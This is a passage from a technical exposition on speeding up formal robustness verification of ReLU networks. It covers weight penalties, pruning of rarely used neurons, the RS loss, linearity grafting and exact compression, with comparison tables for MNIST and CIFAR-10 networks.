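| ℓ1 penalty on weights | 505.3 | 79.13 s | 21.99 s | 82.17% |
| Removal of tiny weights | 502.7 | 19.30 s | 11.71 s | 89.13% |
| ReLU pruning | 278.2 | 9.61 s | 6.43 s | 91.58% |
| RS loss | 101.0 | 4.98 s | 0.49 s | 94.33% |

The solve time in the first row is not comparable with the others because that network had a limit of one hour per image, while the others had two minutes. Images that timed out count as taking the full limit.

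The ℓ1 penalty on weights, which is proportional to the sum of their absolute values, reduced the number of unstable neurons by about two thirds. Smaller weights narrow the neurons' pre-activation ranges, which can make more neurons meet the margin condition. Unlike an activation penalty, this penalty affects neurons across the whole ball because it acts on the weights rather than the outputs.

Xiao and colleagues set every weight smaller than 0.001 in magnitude to zero, which shows the effect of weight sparsity almost in isolation. The number of unstable neurons hardly changed, so the solver had almost the same number of case splits, but each linear program had fewer terms. The solve time fell by nearly half and the build time by about three quarters.

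Tjeng and colleagues found a similar effect in the 500-neuron network that had many unstable neurons. They set the smallest 80% of the weights in its first layer and 25% in its output layer to zero. The average verification time fell from 312.4 to 69.7 seconds, and the share of images for which verification timed out fell from 16.45% to 3.23%. Test error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%. They enlarged the remaining weights to keep the sum of absolute weights in each layer the same, so the average width of the first layer's ranges hardly changed. This suggests that the speedup came mainly from simpler linear programs rather than from more stable neurons.

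The last step in the table, the RS loss, made solving 13 times as fast and lowered test accuracy from 98.94% to 98.68%. Total time fell less, from about 16.0 to 5.5 seconds, because computing the bounds still took almost five seconds. Solving became about eight times as fast at ε = 0.2 and about four times as fast at ε = 0.3. At ε = 0.1, a higher weight on the RS loss left the network with 16% as many unstable neurons as without the loss, made solving 65 times as fast, and lowered test accuracy by one percentage point.

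Results on CIFAR-10 were less favorable. At ε = 8/255, the RS loss reduced the average number of unstable neurons from 665.9 to 54.2, or from about 11% to 1% of the network's neurons. The share of images that the verifier could prove robust rose from 7.09% to 20.27%, but test accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45%.

Stability made it easier to prove robustness for the second CIFAR-10 network, but the network may actually be less robust despite its higher share of proofs. Its true robust accuracy is at most 22.74%, because the verifier found counterexamples or wrong answers for the other images. The true robust accuracy of the network trained without the RS loss could be anywhere from 7.09% to 31.28%, the upper limit set by attacks.

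The RS loss helps less when training already produces stable neurons. Shi and colleagues cite a later study in which the loss did not improve certified training.

### Replacing rarely used neurons

The ReLU pruning step in the table applies the 10% rule described earlier, which replaces rarely active neurons with 0 and rarely inactive ones with the identity function. This step removed almost half of the remaining unstable neurons.

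Replacing a rarely active neuron with the constant 0 is the most direct way to turn frequent zeros into stable neurons, but it changes the network. Before the replacement, a neuron that is active on 5% of the images may be unstable in many balls. Afterward, it outputs 0 on every possible input, and the verifier does not have to prove this.

The 10% rule applies to each neuron separately, so it does not limit the total effect of the replacements. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons and each is active on a different 1% of the training images, so all of them qualify for replacement by 0. Replacing one would change the layer's output on only 1% of the images, but replacing all 100 would make its output zero on every image. Xiao and colleagues therefore had to test the accuracy of the pruned network, and their good result on MNIST does not guarantee a similar one for a model in which different inputs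 activate different neurons.

Linearity grafting, a method from 2022, selects unstable neurons that matter little to the network's accuracy and replaces their ReLUs with straight lines, whose slopes and intercepts it then trains. The constant 0 and the identity function are special cases of these lines. If a neuron's pre-activation z ranges from −1 to 3, the constant 0 can differ from the ReLU by up to 3 and the identity by up to 1, but the line 0.75z + 0.375 differs by at most 0.375. Like a stably active neuron, a grafted neuron needs no binary variable and usually outputs no zeros.

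With either method, a proof about the new network does not apply to the old one. This matters if the aim is to prove something about a model already in use, but not if the new network replaces it.

### Stability over every possible image

Exact compression, the aim of Serra and colleagues, avoids this problem by removing only neurons that it has proved stable over the whole input domain. Stably inactive neurons can simply go, but a stably active neuron can go only if other stably active neurons in its layer already supply the same information. On the square [0,1]², for example, three neurons might compute

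z₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 1, z₂ = x₁ − x₂ + 1 and z₃ = 2x₁ + 2.

All three neurons are stably active, and z₃ = z₁ + z₂. If the next layer multiplies z₃ by 5, one can delete the third neuron and add 5 to the weights on z₁ and z₂ instead.

Stability over the whole domain is much harder than stability in a small ball. In the first layer, a neuron is stably inactive over [0,1]ⁿ only if its bias plus the sum of its positive weights is at most 0. With a bias of −2 and positive weights that add up to 3, the pre-activation can reach 1. If a penalty on weights reduces that sum to 1.8, the pre-activation is at most −0.2, so the neuron is stably inactive over the domain and in every ball inside it.

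Serra and colleagues trained their classifiers with an ℓ1 penalty on weights. When the penalty was small enough not to reduce accuracy, they could remove up to 56% of the connections from their CIFAR-10 networks. Unlike ReLU pruning, their method does not depend on how often a neuron is active on the training data. It keeps a neuron that outputs zero on every training image if any valid image, even one that looks like static, could activate it.

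### Four combinations of zeros and stability

Measurements of trained networks now cover three of the four combinations of sparse or dense activations with stable or unstable neurons. Two come from the certified MNIST networks of Tjeng and colleagues. The third comes from the last layer of Wild and Anderson's transformer, which has many zeros and few stable neurons over a region far larger than a ball around one image.

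The clearest example of a layer that is both dense and unstable is still the constructed one, with 20 neurons on a polygon and reversed signs. Most neurons in the 500-neuron MNIST network are unstable, but its counts are compatible with any sparsity from 25.7% to 85.2%.

| Combination | Case | Region | Zeros | Stable neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse and stable | MNIST network certified for ε = 0.1 (measured) | Ball of radius 0.1 | 65% to 68% | At least 97% |
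| Dense and stable | MNIST network certified for ε = 0.4 (measured) | Ball of radius 0.4 | 6% to 9% | At least 96% |
| Sparse and unstable | Last layer of a small transformer (measured) | Any region containing a batch of 16 texts | 97% on average | At most 7.4% |
| Dense and unstable | 20 neurons with reversed signs (constructed) | Polygon with 20 corners | 0% to 10% | 0% |
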